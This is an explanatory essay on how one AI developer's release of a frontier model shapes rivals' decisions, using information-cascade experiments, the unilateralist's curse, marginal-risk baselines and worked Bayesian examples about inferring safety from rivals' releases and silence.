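# After one AI developer acts first: information cascades, "already out there" reasoning and how one release spreads

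## How one developer's first move changes the decision for the rest

Companies that develop advanced AI sometimes hold back a finished model, or hold off on training a much larger one they could train. Often several of them could release or train such a model at about the same time. Once one does, the others face a different decision, even though their own models have not changed. The first mover is the developer that first releases a system or takes a scaling step that others could have taken, and a follower is a developer that decides after seeing the first mover act. Economists have studied how people copy one another's choices, philosophers have studied what goes wrong when any member of a group can act alone, and risk analysts have debated how to measure the danger that one more product adds. Their work bears on what a follower should do.

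For example, on April 7, 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model that had found serious vulnerabilities in widely used software. *When Safety Warnings Accelerate Rivals* (Ding, 2026) recounts that Anthropic restricted access to the model while its Project Glasswing helped defenders patch the affected systems. By the end of April, the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, had evaluated GPT-5.5, a model from Anthropic's rival OpenAI. Willison (2026) reported on his blog that GPT-5.5 was comparable to Mythos at finding security vulnerabilities. According to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*, anyone could use GPT-5.5 in ChatGPT or build on it through OpenAI's programming interface, while Anthropic still limited Mythos to a small group.

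A developer in Anthropic's position could now argue for release in three ways. It could take the rival's release as evidence that such a model is safe enough, say that the risk exists anyway, or point out that it now loses users and revenue to the rival every week it waits. People in a meeting would probably make all three arguments together, but each needs its own check. The questions are what the rival knew, what the developer's own release would add to the risk, and how much the developer would lose by waiting.

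### What did the rival know?

Every developer has a private signal, meaning knowledge from its own tests and judgment that others cannot see. Others can infer a little of that signal from a release. OpenAI would presumably have withheld GPT-5.5 if it had found the model far too dangerous, so the release is evidence that it did not.

How much a follower can learn from a rival's release depends on how the rival reached its decision. The rival may have run tests that the follower never thought of, or it may have run the same tests, got the same results and worried less about them. It may have watched some earlier release and reasoned from that, in which case its choice adds little to what the follower could already see. It may also have released mainly for the money. The follower also needs to know what the rival judged to be safe, because a company releases a model together with safeguards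 that reduce its risk, such as usage filters, access limits and security. A rival's confidence in a heavily filtered model is poor evidence that a lightly filtered one is safe.

Copying can be rational and still end badly. *Algorithmic Approaches to Sequential Decision-Making and Social Epistemology* (2026) describes an information cascade as a situation in which an actor's choice no longer depends on its private signal: enough earlier actors have chosen the same way that it makes sense to follow them even against one's own evidence. If the early actors chose the worse option, the later ones go on choosing it, and their private evidence never comes into play. (An urn experiment, described next, shows how few early choices it takes.)

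### What would the release add?

"Already out there" reasoning is the argument that a capability exists elsewhere, so releasing one's own model adds little or no risk. A developer can make this argument without claiming that the model is safe. The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) gives a plain version: if a model merely replicates capabilities that are already cheap and accessible, "its net added risk is minimal".

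Marginal risk is the risk a system adds to a stated baseline, as opposed to the total risk. Developers have several baselines to choose from. In *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors*, Williams, Dreksler and colleagues (2025) list human performance, the state of the world at some earlier date, the company's own previous model and a competitor's model. They think marginal risk is generally a sensible measure, partly because total risk is so hard to quantify when catastrophes are rare, but they worry about using a competitor's model as the baseline.

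A hypothetical example shows why the choice of baseline matters. Suppose the yearly chance of some catastrophe was 1% before there were any capable AI models, the rival's release raised it to 3%, and a second comparable release would raise it to 3.2%. The follower adds 0.2 percentage points compared with a world that already has the rival's model, while the two models together add 2.2 points compared with a world without AI. Both figures are correct, so a developer could report only the 0.2 without lying. But if nine more developers follow and each adds another 0.2 points, the ten followers together add 2 points, as much as the first mover did, even though each could truthfully call its own share small.

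The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare, Prunkl and colleagues, 2026) also warns, without giving figures, that the marginal risk of each release may look acceptable while the total risk rises substantially. *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* reviewed developers' published policies and found them inconsistent about whether the baseline excludes modern AI or includes the most dangerous models already available. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (April 2026) still found no baseline that developers shared.

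Even with an agreed baseline, the follower has to find out what the rival's model can do and how well the rival protects it. Williams and colleagues doubt that companies can do this reliably. A rival's public claims may be incomplete or exaggerated, and it may keep some safeguards confidential. Testing the model from outside will not reveal everything the rival did before release. Companies struggle to assess even their own models. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in 2025, it applied stricter protections while still unsure whether the model had crossed the threshold requiring them. For Mythos and GPT-5.5, the UK institute had at least compared the models' capabilities, but the safeguards still had to be assessed.

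It also matters whether the rival could take its model back. Anyone can download, run and modify the parameters of an open-weight model, and its developer cannot recall them. Hosting sites can delete their copies, but Bengio and colleagues point out that a determined person can still find one elsewhere. A company that runs a model on its own servers can fix it for every user at once, or withdraw it. If a follower publishes open weights because a comparable hosted model is already available, the hosted model could be fixed or withdrawn the next week, but the follower could not undo its own release. Whether a second comparable model adds almost no risk depends on the kind of harm and on who would use the model.

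### What would waiting cost?

Competitive pressure is the loss a developer faces by holding back while a rival gains users, revenue or position. It has no bearing on whether the model is dangerous, so a company can feel the pressure even when it is sure its model is risky.

Companies rarely give this as their reason. Many have a safety framework, a published policy on which capabilities require which safeguards. Williams and colleagues reviewed these frameworks in October 2025 and found none that openly mentioned competitive disadvantage. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) now comes close to doing so. Anthropic argues that if one developer paused to put safety measures in place while others carried on without strong ones, the world could end up less safe, because the least careful companies would "set the pace" and the careful ones could no longer do useful safety work at the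 frontier. It says this situation "has not yet arisen" but thinks it likely enough to prepare for.

The claim that waiting would harm the world is bigger than the claim that it would harm Anthropic, and harder to check. Anthropic can estimate its own lost revenue. To show that its absence from the frontier would make everyone less safe, it has to show that its safety work depends on being there, that the work makes a real difference, and that one more competitor at the frontier does not push the others to hurry. Anthropic is not a neutral judge of those points, but that doesn't make it wrong about them.

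Some experimental evidence supports the idea that position in a race affects people's choices. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) found that players' unsafe choices varied with what their opponent had done and whether they were ahead or behind, while a change in the level of risk made no significant difference. This result comes from exploratory analysis, done after the study's two pre-registered hypotheses had failed, so it deserves some caution.

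A first mover can also put pressure on rivals without releasing anything. Ding models a laboratory that publishes verified evidence of a dangerous capability while a rival decides whether to speed up its research. The warning makes the rival expect more harm from rushing, because the hazard is now confirmed. But advanced projects produce dangerous findings more often, so the rival also has reason to think the laboratory has made progress worth pursuing. In Ding's numerical example, the warning raises the probability that the laboratory is advanced from 22% to 70%, before accounting for the fact that laboratories choose what to disclose. The rival's expected return from speeding up then changes from a loss of 1.4 units to a gain of 1. Advanced laboratories have more to lose from being chased, so they disclose less often, which weakens the effect but does not remove it.

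So an announcement of danger can make a rival go faster even when the rival fully believes it. It is unknown whether this happened in April 2026. Anthropic was the first to announce such a model and OpenAI was the first to offer one to everyone, but Ding notes that public records cannot establish whether the announcement changed OpenAI's schedule.

### Telling the reasons apart

A change in the rival's situation can weaken some of the three reasons without affecting the others. If OpenAI withdrew GPT-5.5 tomorrow because it cost too much to run, whatever the release had revealed about safety would still hold. But other developers could no longer claim that the risk exists anyway, and most of the competitive pressure would disappear.

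Suppose instead that GPT-5.5 stayed on the market and turned out to have caused serious harm. Its release would then be evidence against releasing a similar model. Other developers could still reason that GPT-5.5 was "already out there", so a similar model would add no harm. They only need this argument when the model is harmful. The pressure to follow would last as long as customers kept using GPT-5.5.

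A developer may argue that it can release its model whether or not a rival's released model is safe. If the rival's model is safe, so is its own, and if the rival's is dangerous, the danger already exists. This is a reasonable argument, but it doesn't use the rival's release as evidence of safety. It holds only if the two models are truly alike, including their safeguards, and the second release adds almost no danger. If either condition fails, the developer still has to estimate how likely its model is to be safe.

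### The unilateralist's curse, and where it stops

The best-known analysis of first movers is *The Unilateralist’s Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016). The curse is that when many actors can each take a step alone, the most optimistic one decides whether it happens, so harmful steps happen too often. It resembles a known problem with auctions, where the winner is often the bidder who most overestimated the item's value.

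In the unilateralist's curse model, *N* actors each consider the same initiative, whose true value is *V*. Each sees an estimate equal to *V* plus a random error and acts if the estimate is positive. With five actors, a true value of −1 and independent errors from a standard normal distribution, each actor wrongly acts if its error exceeds 1, which has probability 0.16. The chance that all five correctly hold back is 0.84 to the fifth power, or about 0.42, so the probability that at least one acts is about 0.58. An initiative that all five would reject if they knew its true value therefore goes ahead more often than not. This high probability comes from the number of actors, since none of them is reckless, selfish or biased towards optimism.

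Armstrong (2016), in *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse*, accepts the argument but thinks institutions often contain the problem in practice. A chemist who is too hopeful about a molecule does little harm, because the drug must still go through years of testing. Armstrong expects the curse to be a problem where there is a small chance of extreme harm, where regulation is weak and where the technology is new, and he names future AI as a case of all three.

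Bostrom and colleagues make two assumptions that are very important for followers. The actors judge independently, so none learns from what another does, and in the basic model it matters "only whether at least one of them" acts.

That second assumption guarantees that "already out there" reasoning is correct, because it means that once somebody has taken the step, a second actor who takes it changes nothing. This fits several of their examples quite well. When one magazine has printed the mechanism of the hydrogen bomb, a second magazine gives little away by printing it again. The assumption fits less well when one nation sprays sulphate aerosols to cool the planet, since a second nation that joined in would presumably cool it further. AI models are more like the aerosols, because a second model can bring new users and different abilities.

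Bostrom and colleagues' model also leaves out competitive pressure, because its actors care only about the common good. Nor does it cover Anthropic's public-spirited version of that pressure. Bostrom and colleagues assume that the value of the initiative does not depend on who undertakes it, whereas Anthropic argues that it matters which developer is in front.

The model therefore doesn't cover followers, and its advice no longer applies once somebody has acted. Bostrom and colleagues suggest that a careful actor imagine that everyone else has decided against the step, so that its own choice is decisive, and ask whether the step would still look good. A follower is no longer in that position, because at least one other actor was in favour. It knows what the first actor chose but not why, and its own release may do further harm. To cover followers, we need to ask how much a follower should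 learn from the first actor's choice and how much harm its own release would add.

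## The urn experiment: how people come to copy earlier choices

Two papers explain how people can end up copying one another even when each of them reasons well. *A Simple Model of Herd Behavior* (Banerjee, 1992) shows that people who sensibly take earlier decisions into account end up doing what others do instead of using what they know themselves, which leaves the group worse off. *A Theory of Fads, Fashion, Custom, and Cultural Change in Informational Cascades* (Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch, 1992) uses the same idea to explain why whole groups conform and then suddenly change their minds.

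In Banerjee's model, people search for the one right point on a line, and a near miss earns nothing. Some people have no tip, and those who have one cannot tell whether it is exactly right or worthless. Anyone who sees an earlier choice may therefore do better to copy it than to pick a point close to it. Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch studied a simpler case with two options, which Anderson and Holt (1997) turned into a laboratory game.

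The game uses a red urn, in which two thirds of the balls are red, and a blue urn, in which two thirds are blue. The experimenter secretly picks one urn at random. Players take turns privately drawing a ball from it, putting the ball back and announcing which urn they think it is. A correct guess earns money. Players hear every guess but see only their own ball. In a comparison with AI developers, the urn stands for whether a certain kind of model is safe, the ball for a developer's own test results, and the guess for its decision to release or hold back.

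### One player at a time

*Information Cascades and Social Learning* (Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and colleagues, 2021), a survey of the field, calls the first players Ann, Bob and Carol. To combine evidence using Bayes' rule, a player starts with 1-to-1 odds of red against blue and multiplies them by the likelihood ratio of each new observation, meaning how many times as probable that observation is if the urn is red than if it is blue. A red ball has a likelihood ratio of 2, because the probability of drawing one is 2/3 from the red urn and 1/3 from the blue urn. A blue ball has a ratio of 1/2.

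Suppose Ann draws red. Her odds are 2 to 1, so she guesses red, and everyone can work out which ball she drew.

Bob counts Ann's red ball along with the ball he draws. If he also draws red, the odds are 4 to 1 in favor of red, and he guesses red. If he draws blue, the two balls cancel out, the odds are even, and he tosses a coin.

Carol hears two guesses of red. She knows Ann drew red, but Bob may have drawn blue and tossed a coin. If the urn is red, Bob guesses red with probability 2/3 + (1/3 × 1/2) = 5/6. If it is blue, the probability is 1/3 + (2/3 × 1/2) = 2/3. His guess therefore has a likelihood ratio of 5/4, which makes it much weaker evidence than a ball Carol could see. Combined with Ann's ratio of 2, it puts the odds of a red urn at 5 to 2 before Carol looks at her own ball. If she draws blue, the odds fall to 5 to 4, and red is still the better guess, with a probability of 5/9.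 If she draws red, they rise to 5 to 1. Carol guesses red either way, so she is in an information cascade.

Dan, the fourth player, can work out that Carol would have guessed red whatever she drew. Her guess therefore has a likelihood ratio of exactly 1, and he learns nothing from it. He faces the same 5 to 2 odds that Carol did, so he copies too, as does everyone after him. After a hundred guesses of red, the odds are still 5 to 2. Someone who mistook ten of those guesses for ten red balls would put the odds at 1,024 to 1.

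If Ann and Bob disagree, their draws cancel out and Carol is in Ann's original position. She follows her own ball, and Dan is then in Bob's position. A cascade begins as soon as one colour leads by two guesses.

Nobody in this story makes a mistake, and Carol gives herself the best available chance of being right by copying. But when she copies, later players can't tell from her choice which ball she drew, and she has no reason to consider that loss.

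### How often the copying goes wrong

Suppose the urn is red. Ann guesses correctly with probability 2/3, and Bob then makes the same guess with probability 5/6, so both are right with probability 5/9. Ann guesses wrongly with probability 1/3. Bob then also guesses wrongly if he draws blue (1/3) or if he draws red but guesses blue after the coin flip (2/3 × 1/2 = 1/3), so both are wrong with probability 1/3 × 2/3 = 2/9. In the remaining 2/9 of cases they disagree, and the game in effect starts again.

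Each fresh start has the same chances, so the players eventually settle on the right urn with probability 5/7 and on the wrong one with probability 2/7. A cascade usually begins within the first four players, since the chance that none has begun by then is (2/9)², or about 5%.

We can judge how good or bad 2/7 is by comparing it with how well players could do alone, or if they all showed the balls they drew and went with the majority.

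| How a player decides | Chance of a wrong guess |
|---|---|
| Own ball only | 33.3% |
| Late in a long line, seeing only earlier guesses | 28.6% |
| Three balls pooled | 25.9% |
| Nine balls pooled | 14.5% |
| Twenty-one balls pooled | 5.6% |

When each ball is right two times in three, a player who hears a thousand guesses does less than five percentage points better than one who hears none. Seeing three balls would help more, and players who pooled enough balls would almost never be wrong. Bikhchandani and colleagues calculate that, however accurate the balls are, players who see only each other's guesses get less than half of the improvement that pooling would eventually give them. With balls that are right two times in three, they get a seventh of it.

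If Bob always trusts his own ball when he is torn, instead of tossing a coin, his guess reveals what he drew, and the long-run chance of a wrong cascade falls from 2/7 to 1/5. Bikhchandani and colleagues point out that a slightly overconfident Bob therefore helps everyone who guesses after him.

The group can do worse if Ann's ball is known to be slightly more reliable than the others'. Bob then copies her choice instead of flipping a coin, and everyone after him copies it too. The whole line depends on one ball, and the chance of error goes back up to nearly a third. According to the Talmud, judges on the ancient Hebrew high court voted in reverse order of seniority, which kept the junior judges from deferring to the senior ones. A developer known for careful testing could have the same effect as Ann if it releases first, unless its tests are much better than everyone else's.

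### Why a cascade is easy to break

The evidence behind a cascade stays at 5 to 2, even when the agreement looks overwhelming. Suppose that after a thousand guesses of red, the experimenter draws a blue ball and shows it to everyone. The odds on red fall to 5 to 4. If the next player also draws blue, the odds become 5 to 8 and she guesses blue; if she draws red, she guesses red. Her guess depends on her own ball again, so later players can learn from it. If the experimenter showed three blue balls instead of one, the odds would fall to 5 to 16, and even a player who drew red should guess blue.

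A cascade can break just because the right answer might have changed. In one of the survey's examples, there is a 10% chance that the experimenter picks an urn afresh after a hundred players have guessed, and so a 5% chance that the right answer changes. The next player goes back to relying on her own ball, and a new cascade forms. The probability that the common guess changes is a little over 9%, almost twice the probability that the right answer does.

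People also conform because standing out would bring punishment or some other loss. This kind of conformity is much more likely to persist after bad news, so a developer's reaction to a credible report of danger is a clue to why it followed a rival.

The public blue ball changes later guesses but not earlier ones. Similarly, bad news may stop the next developer, but it doesn't remove open weights that others have already published.

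### What people did in the laboratory

Anderson and Holt had six players in each line, and each player's ball indicated the correct urn two times in three. Goeree and co-authors later tabulated 45 of the sequences. A cascade formed and held until the last player in 64% of them, and formed but broke in another 27%. Players whose own ball contradicted the cascade went against it more than a quarter of the time, and a few went against it even when their ball agreed. So cascades occur among real people, but less reliably than in theory. With only six players, a cascade also had little time to break, since it could start with the third player at the earliest.

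In *Self-Correcting Information Cascades* (2007), Goeree, Palfrey and colleagues ran the game with lines of 20 and 40 players. The players, students at Caltech and UCLA, earned a dollar for a right guess and ten cents for a wrong one. The balls pointed to the correct urn either five or six times in nine. In the working-paper version, they reported 322 sequences. Theory predicts a single cascade lasting to the end in nearly all of them, but this happened in 25. In the other 297, at least one cascade formed and collapsed, often several times. With the more reliable balls, lines of 20 went through about three cascades on average.

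On average across the versions of the game, 84% of the players who broke a cascade had drawn a ball that contradicted it, so later players could learn something from the break. Goeree and colleagues explain these breaks with a model in which people sometimes choose the worse option, more often when the expected loss is small, and everyone knows that others do this. Every guess then carries some information, and beliefs move slowly towards the truth. When a wrong cascade broke, the next one was right in more than 21% of cases, while a right cascade was followed by a wrong one in less than 6%.

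"Self-correcting" overstates this, because with the more reliable balls, a wrong cascade that broke formed again around the same wrong urn about 70% of the time in lines of 20, and 80% in lines of 40. One extra session used balls that were right three times in four, and 28 of its 30 sequences had a cascade that never broke. One session is thin evidence, but it suggests that better private information makes people trust one another's choices more and makes their cascades harder to break. Such cascades are more often right, but by the coin-toss arithmetic about 19% would still be wrong.

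### Do people follow others too little?

Some players break cascades, so people may copy less than they should. Weizsäcker (2010), in *Do We Follow Others When We Should?*, tested this by pooling data from 13 experiments. For each combination of earlier guesses and ball drawn, he estimated how often going against one's own ball would have been correct. A player who wants to be right should go against the ball whenever it is more likely to be wrong than right. The average player did so only when the odds that the ball was wrong were higher than 2 to 1. In the 2008 working paper, Weizsäcker estimated that players earned 53% of the possible payoff in situations where they should have followed others, hardly more than they would have earned by guessing at random.

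The effect was smaller in Ziegelmeyer, March and Krügel's (2012) *Do We Follow Others when We Should?*, a comment on Weizsäcker's paper with the same main title. Weizsäcker had estimated the accuracy of the balls from the data, although the experimenters had told the players the true figure. Such estimates can be badly wrong in small samples. For four versions of the game, they implied that the first player, with nobody to follow, should guess against her own ball. Ziegelmeyer and colleagues used the true accuracy and a slightly different collection of 30,683 decisions by 2,948 people. They found that the average player switched once the chance that the ball was misleading reached 61%, or odds of about 1.6 to 1. When following others was the more profitable choice, players did so 60% of the time, against 44% in Weizsäcker's analysis, and earned 87% of what the best choice would have brought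 them. In a later experiment by Ziegelmeyer and colleagues, with almost 20,000 observations, the bias nearly vanished.

So people probably do lean modestly towards their own evidence. Even when this is a mistake for the player, it can help the others in line, as with the overconfident Bob, because they learn something from a guess based on private evidence.

Other experiments come closer to the situation of companies that watch each other for years. In *Learning Through Imitation* (Agranov, Lopez-Moctezuma and colleagues, 2026), 606 people played a guessing game. Most sat in groups of eight and guessed again in each of 20 rounds, receiving a new ball every time. Each ball indicated the right answer 60% of the time. When everyone could see everyone's balls, players guessed right more often if they could also see the others' past guesses, although those guesses contained no new evidence. Players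 relied on the guesses mostly when the counts of red and blue were close and the balls were hard to add up. Imitation can evidently help people interpret evidence they already have.

Players who saw only their own balls and the others' guesses did better than players who guessed alone, but groups of eight did no better than groups of four. Larger groups did better only when players could see one another's balls. Similarly, a developer may learn little more from watching eight rivals than from watching four if it can see only what they release.

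People also tend to miss how much earlier choices overlap. Agranov and colleagues describe an experiment by Eyster, Rabin and Weizsäcker (2018) in which four players guessed at the same time after seeing the earlier rounds. The four guesses partly repeat the same history, so a careful player should discount them and sometimes do the opposite of what the previous players did. Players rarely did this, and on average they would have earned more by ignoring everyone else. Similarly, if four developers release similar models in the same month after watching the same first mover, their rivals would be wrong to count the releases as four independent judgments of safety.

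### Developers can wait

Ann has to guess first in the urn game, but AI developers choose when to move, and a developer that waits may learn from a rival. Chamley and Gale (1994) analysed this choice of timing in *Information Revelation and Strategic Delay in a Model of Investment*, for investors whose returns do not depend on what the others do.

A small example shows why a developer might wait for a rival to act first. Suppose a developer gains 2 from a release if the model is safe and loses 3 if it is dangerous. Its own tests, as reliable as a ball from the urn, were favourable, so it puts the probability that the model is safe at 2/3. Releasing now is worth (2/3 × 2) − (1/3 × 3) = 1/3. Now suppose a rival with independent tests of the same quality is about to decide, and will release only if its results are favourable. The developer puts the probability of that at 5/9. If the rival releases,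 the probability of safety rises to 4/5 and the developer's own release is worth 1. If the rival holds back, the probability falls to 1/2, and the developer does better to hold back too and get nothing. Waiting is therefore worth 5/9, which is better than releasing now as long as the loss from delay is smaller than the difference.

But the rival can make the same calculation, and if both wait, neither learns anything. Chamley and Gale find that the outcome is inefficient because delay lowers payoffs, and Ohio State University's lecture notes on the model describe a bias towards investing too little. This bias is the opposite of the unilateralist's curse, in which more actors make a harmful step more likely. In Chamley and Gale's model, extra players beyond a certain number join those who wait.

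Chamley and Gale find that if players can respond to each other almost immediately, the game ends quickly, sometimes in a cascade of inaction in which everyone gives up on the investment. With longer gaps between decisions, herding is no longer possible. With very many players, a period of low investment ends in either a surge or a collapse. A long quiet spell followed by a burst of AI releases would therefore be consistent with developers learning from each other, even without competitive pressure. The developer that ends the wait is also likely to be one of the more optimistic, so its move is weaker evidence than Ann's guess.

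Real developers do affect each other's payoffs. Thijssen, Huisman and Kort (2003), in *The Effects of Information on Strategic Investment and Welfare*, modelled two firms that receive imperfect news about a risky project. The firm that invests first can win a larger share of the market, while the second can learn from the first. The firms rush to invest if the first advantage is bigger, and try to outwait each other if the second is. AI developers could face either situation. A company that could gain a large lead from an early release has reason to hurry, while one that could be blamed for the first accident has reason to let another company go first.

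Waiting can also reduce testing. Drawing a ball in the urn game takes no effort, but safety evaluations take staff and time. In *Strategic investment evaluation*, Kirpalani and Madsen (2023) studied two firms that decide both how fast to gather information and when to invest, and found that each is tempted to rely on the other's research as well as to delay. A follower that counts on the first mover's tests may therefore run fewer of its own. If the first mover also expected to learn from the follower, both releases may rest on less evidence than either company supposes.

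### Other differences from the urn

A wrong guess of red costs an urn player as much as a wrong guess of blue, but releasing a dangerous model by mistake could do far more harm than delaying a safe one. A cautious developer might therefore want to be 90% sure that a model is safe, which means odds of 9 to 1. Suppose it watches a series of less cautious developers, each of which releases whenever safety seems more likely than not. However many of them release, their choices alone can't raise the odds of safety above 5 to 2. A favourable test of its own would raise the odds to 5 to 1, or 83%, which is still below the cautious developer's threshold, so it should not join the cascade.

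Developers also have more than two options. They can release to a few customers, add filters, or publish a weaker version. When people can adjust their choices finely, each choice normally reveals some of what they know, and Bikhchandani and colleagues explain that complete cascades then usually do not occur. Chari and Kehoe (2002), in *On the Robustness of Herds*, argue that herds still occur in this case once investors can choose when to move. The details of an AI release are therefore worth examining, because a rival that gives access to 50 vetted customers reveals something quite different about its tests from one that opens the model to everyone.

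Developers also publish some test results, and outside bodies such as the UK's AI Security Institute evaluate some of their models. This is closer to pooling the balls, and it should make mistaken copying less likely. But the table above assumes independent draws. If five laboratories run the same test with the same blind spot, their results are worth closer to one ball than five. Publishing a little can even make things worse. In the urn game, one public result only slightly more reliable than a private ball puts every player in a cascade from the start, and leaves the group less accurate than if they had never seen it.

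An experimenter can identify a cascade because the computer has recorded every ball drawn, but an outsider who sees only the choices usually cannot. Goeree and colleagues show that, if players can break ties as they like, any sequence of guesses is consistent with perfectly rational play for some set of balls. Similarly, five AI releases in a row could mean that all five companies found their models safe, or that the last three had worrying results and set them aside because the first two had gone ahead. Telling these apart would require knowing what each company's own tests had found before it decided.

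## Five developers: what a first release says about safety

Players in the urn game hear every guess, but a developer watching its rivals hears mostly about releases. A company that tests a model and then holds it back seldom says so. A follower therefore has to decide how to interpret one release and no news from several other developers, and the lack of news can matter more than the release.

Suppose five developers could each take the same step, such as releasing a model with a new and possibly dangerous ability. Before any testing, the step is equally likely to be safe or unsafe. Each developer then runs its own tests, which give the right answer 70% of the time, independently of the others. A favourable result therefore has a likelihood ratio of 0.7/0.3, or 7/3, and an unfavourable one 3/7. Four of the developers release if their own result is favourable and hold back otherwise. The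 fifth, the follower, gets an unfavourable result, which alone implies a 30% chance that the step is safe, and then learns that a rival has released.

### One release, three estimates

The follower might treat the release as one favourable result from a randomly chosen rival. It would then multiply its odds of 3/7 by 7/3 and get even odds, a 50% chance that the step is safe. This would be correct if the follower had picked one rival in advance, asked whether it had released, and been told yes.

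But the follower heard the news because one of its four rivals released, not because it had picked a rival to watch, and at least one of the four would probably have released even a dangerous model. If the step is safe, the chance that at least one of them gets a favourable result is 1 − 0.3⁴, or 0.992. If it is dangerous, the chance is still 1 − 0.7⁴, or 0.760. Dividing the first by the second gives a likelihood ratio of only 1.31, which puts the follower's probability that the step is safe at 36%. With nine rivals, the ratio would be 1.04, and a release by one of them would be almost no evidence of safety.

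Now suppose the follower learns that the other three rivals had comparable models, tested them and declined to release. There are now four unfavourable results, including its own, against one favourable. The favourable result cancels one of the four. The remaining three give odds of (3/7)³, or 27 to 343, so the chance of safety is about 7%.

The follower's estimate is 50%, 36% or 7%, depending on how it heard about the release and what it knows about the other three developers. The table gives the estimates for a follower that knows how all four rivals decided.

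| Rivals that released, out of four that ran tests | Chance of safety if the follower's own result is unfavourable | Chance of safety if it is favourable |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1% | 7% |
| One | 7% | 30% |
| Two | 30% | 70% |
| Three | 70% | 93% |
| Four | 93% | 99% |

A follower that knows only that at least one rival released has to average over the last four rows, which gives the 36%. A follower that knows exactly one rival released should think the step is probably dangerous, even if its own result was favourable. The table also assumes that the rivals decided independently, rather than copying one another as in a cascade.

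In the earlier example, a developer gains 2 from a safe release and loses 3 from a dangerous one, so it needs a 60% chance of safety to justify following. All three estimates fall below that. A follower that puts the chance at 50% may feel that one more encouraging test would be enough, but one that puts it at 7% would reach only 16% after another favourable result of the same quality.

### When a rival's silence counts

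A developer with a comparable model stays silent if its result is unfavourable, which happens 30% of the time if the step is safe and 70% if it is dangerous. Its silence therefore has a likelihood ratio of 3/7. A developer with no comparable model stays silent either way, so its silence has a ratio of 1 and the follower can ignore it. If none of the other three rivals could have released, the follower's estimate that the step is safe returns to 50%. The estimate is 30% if one could have released but declined, and 16% if two did.

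Herrera and Hörner (2013), in *Biased social learning*, analysed this problem for investors who see when others invest but never see them decline. Investors arrive at random times, so a quiet period may mean that several people looked and said no, or that nobody looked. They find that mistaken cascades can still occur when there is a limit to how strong anyone's private evidence can be. Whether hiding refusals makes cascades more or less likely depends on the distribution of strong and weak evidence among investors.

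A follower can use the same method when it doesn't know why its rivals are silent. Suppose it thinks there is a 50% chance that each silent rival has a comparable model and has finished testing it. Each rival then has a 65% chance of staying silent if the step is safe and an 85% chance if it is dangerous. Given three silent rivals, the release and the follower's own result, the chance that the step is safe is 31%.

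The same calculation shows how the estimate should change over time. Right after the first release, the other three may not have finished their tests, so their silence means little and the follower is close to 50%. As the weeks pass, it becomes more likely that they have finished and decided against releasing, and the estimate falls towards 7%. (Months without visible harm could push it back up, which is an argument that came up over OpenAI's GPT-2 model in 2019.)

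Some developers would stay silent whatever their tests found, for example because they have no product that could use the model or have a policy against releasing anything of the kind. The follower can't learn anything about the test results from such a company's silence, even though the company could have released the model. A rival's silence is evidence only if a better result would have led the rival to release.

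Developers that lack a comparable model are sometimes relevant too. Bostrom and colleagues raise this when they ask who should have a vote on a risky step. Some actors cannot take the step because they judged it a bad idea early on and stopped developing the means. If a laboratory abandoned a line of research for safety reasons, a follower that counts only developers with a finished model leaves out one of the most sceptical judgments. That judgment probably deserves less weight than a refusal based on test results, because the laboratory would have made it before there was a model to test.

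A follower could narrow the range between 50% and 7% by asking its rivals whether they had a comparable model and why they held it back. That may take less work than another round of its own tests. But rivals may not want to reveal what they have built, and explaining exactly why a model is dangerous can help people misuse it.

### Shared tests, better tests and bolder companies

The 7% estimate depends on the three refusals being separate pieces of evidence. If the three rivals all relied on the same test, their refusals count only once, and the estimate rises to 30%. If the follower used that test too, its own result adds no further evidence, and the estimate rises to 50%. Counting a shared test only once can also lower an estimate. A follower that sees three releases and one refusal would normally put the chance of safety at 70%, but the estimate falls to 30% if the three that released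 all relied on one test.

Sharing a test also makes it less likely that any developer takes a dangerous step. If all five developers act on independent tests that are each right 70% of the time, at least one of them will take the step 83% of the time. If all five rely on a single such test, they take it only 30% of the time. But when that test is wrong, all five take the step, so no developer's refusal prompts the others to reconsider.

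A first mover may have better tests than its rivals. Suppose its tests are right 90% of the time, so that its release has a likelihood ratio of 9. A follower whose own result was unfavourable, and who knows nothing about the other three rivals, should then put the chance of safety at 79%. If the follower learns that those three tested and declined to release, it should lower that estimate to 23%. The first mover's tests would have to be right about 97% of the time to offset all four unfavourable results and bring the odds back to even.

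There is little reason to expect the developer that moves first to be the best informed. *Digital minds advocacy and the unilateralist's curse*, a blog post about organisations that campaign on the treatment of AI systems that might deserve moral consideration, points out that error-prone actors take harmful steps more often than reliable ones. If one rival's tests are right 90% of the time and another's 60%, the less reliable rival is four times as likely to release a dangerous model. If the less reliable rival releases and the more reliable one declines, the odds that the model is safe are 1 to 6 before the follower considers its own test result.

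Less risk-averse actors should also move first more often, according to the post. If a company would release even after an unfavourable result, its release is no evidence of what its tests found. The follower's estimate in the example then stays at 30%, or falls to 3% if the other three rivals declined. A release is weak evidence if the company always releases after a favourable result and, because it needs the revenue, half the time after an unfavourable one. The likelihood ratio is then 0.85/0.65, or about 1.31, which raises the follower's estimate to 36% if the follower knows nothing about the other three.

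If the first company to release has the same evidence as everyone else but accepts a larger chance of disaster, the follower learns about that company's priorities and hardly anything about the model. A release by an unusually cautious company is much more informative. If it releases only when it is 90% certain that a model is safe, it must have had better evidence than a test that is right 70% of the time.

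### Would rational developers correct for this?

So far the four rivals have acted on their own results without considering what the others' might be. *Rational Unilateralists Aren't So Cursed*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argues that rational actors would not ignore each other's likely results, and that people who cite the unilateralist's curse often forget this. Its argument comes from research on juries.

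Feddersen and Pesendorfer (1998), in *Convicting the Innocent*, studied juries that must be unanimous to convict. A juror's vote affects the verdict only if all the others vote to convict. If they do, they presumably saw evidence of guilt, so a juror whose own evidence points to innocence has reason to doubt it and vote to convict too. When every juror thinks this way, requiring unanimity can produce many wrongful convictions and wrongful acquittals, and a larger jury may be more likely to convict an innocent person.

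Developers face the reverse of this situation, because a dangerous model stays unreleased only if everyone holds back. Suppose a developer has a favourable result but cannot see what the other four will do. If it follows the advice of Bostrom and colleagues, it imagines that all four have held back, which implies that all four got unfavourable results. With four unfavourable results and one favourable, the chance that the model is safe is 7%, so the developer should hold back too.

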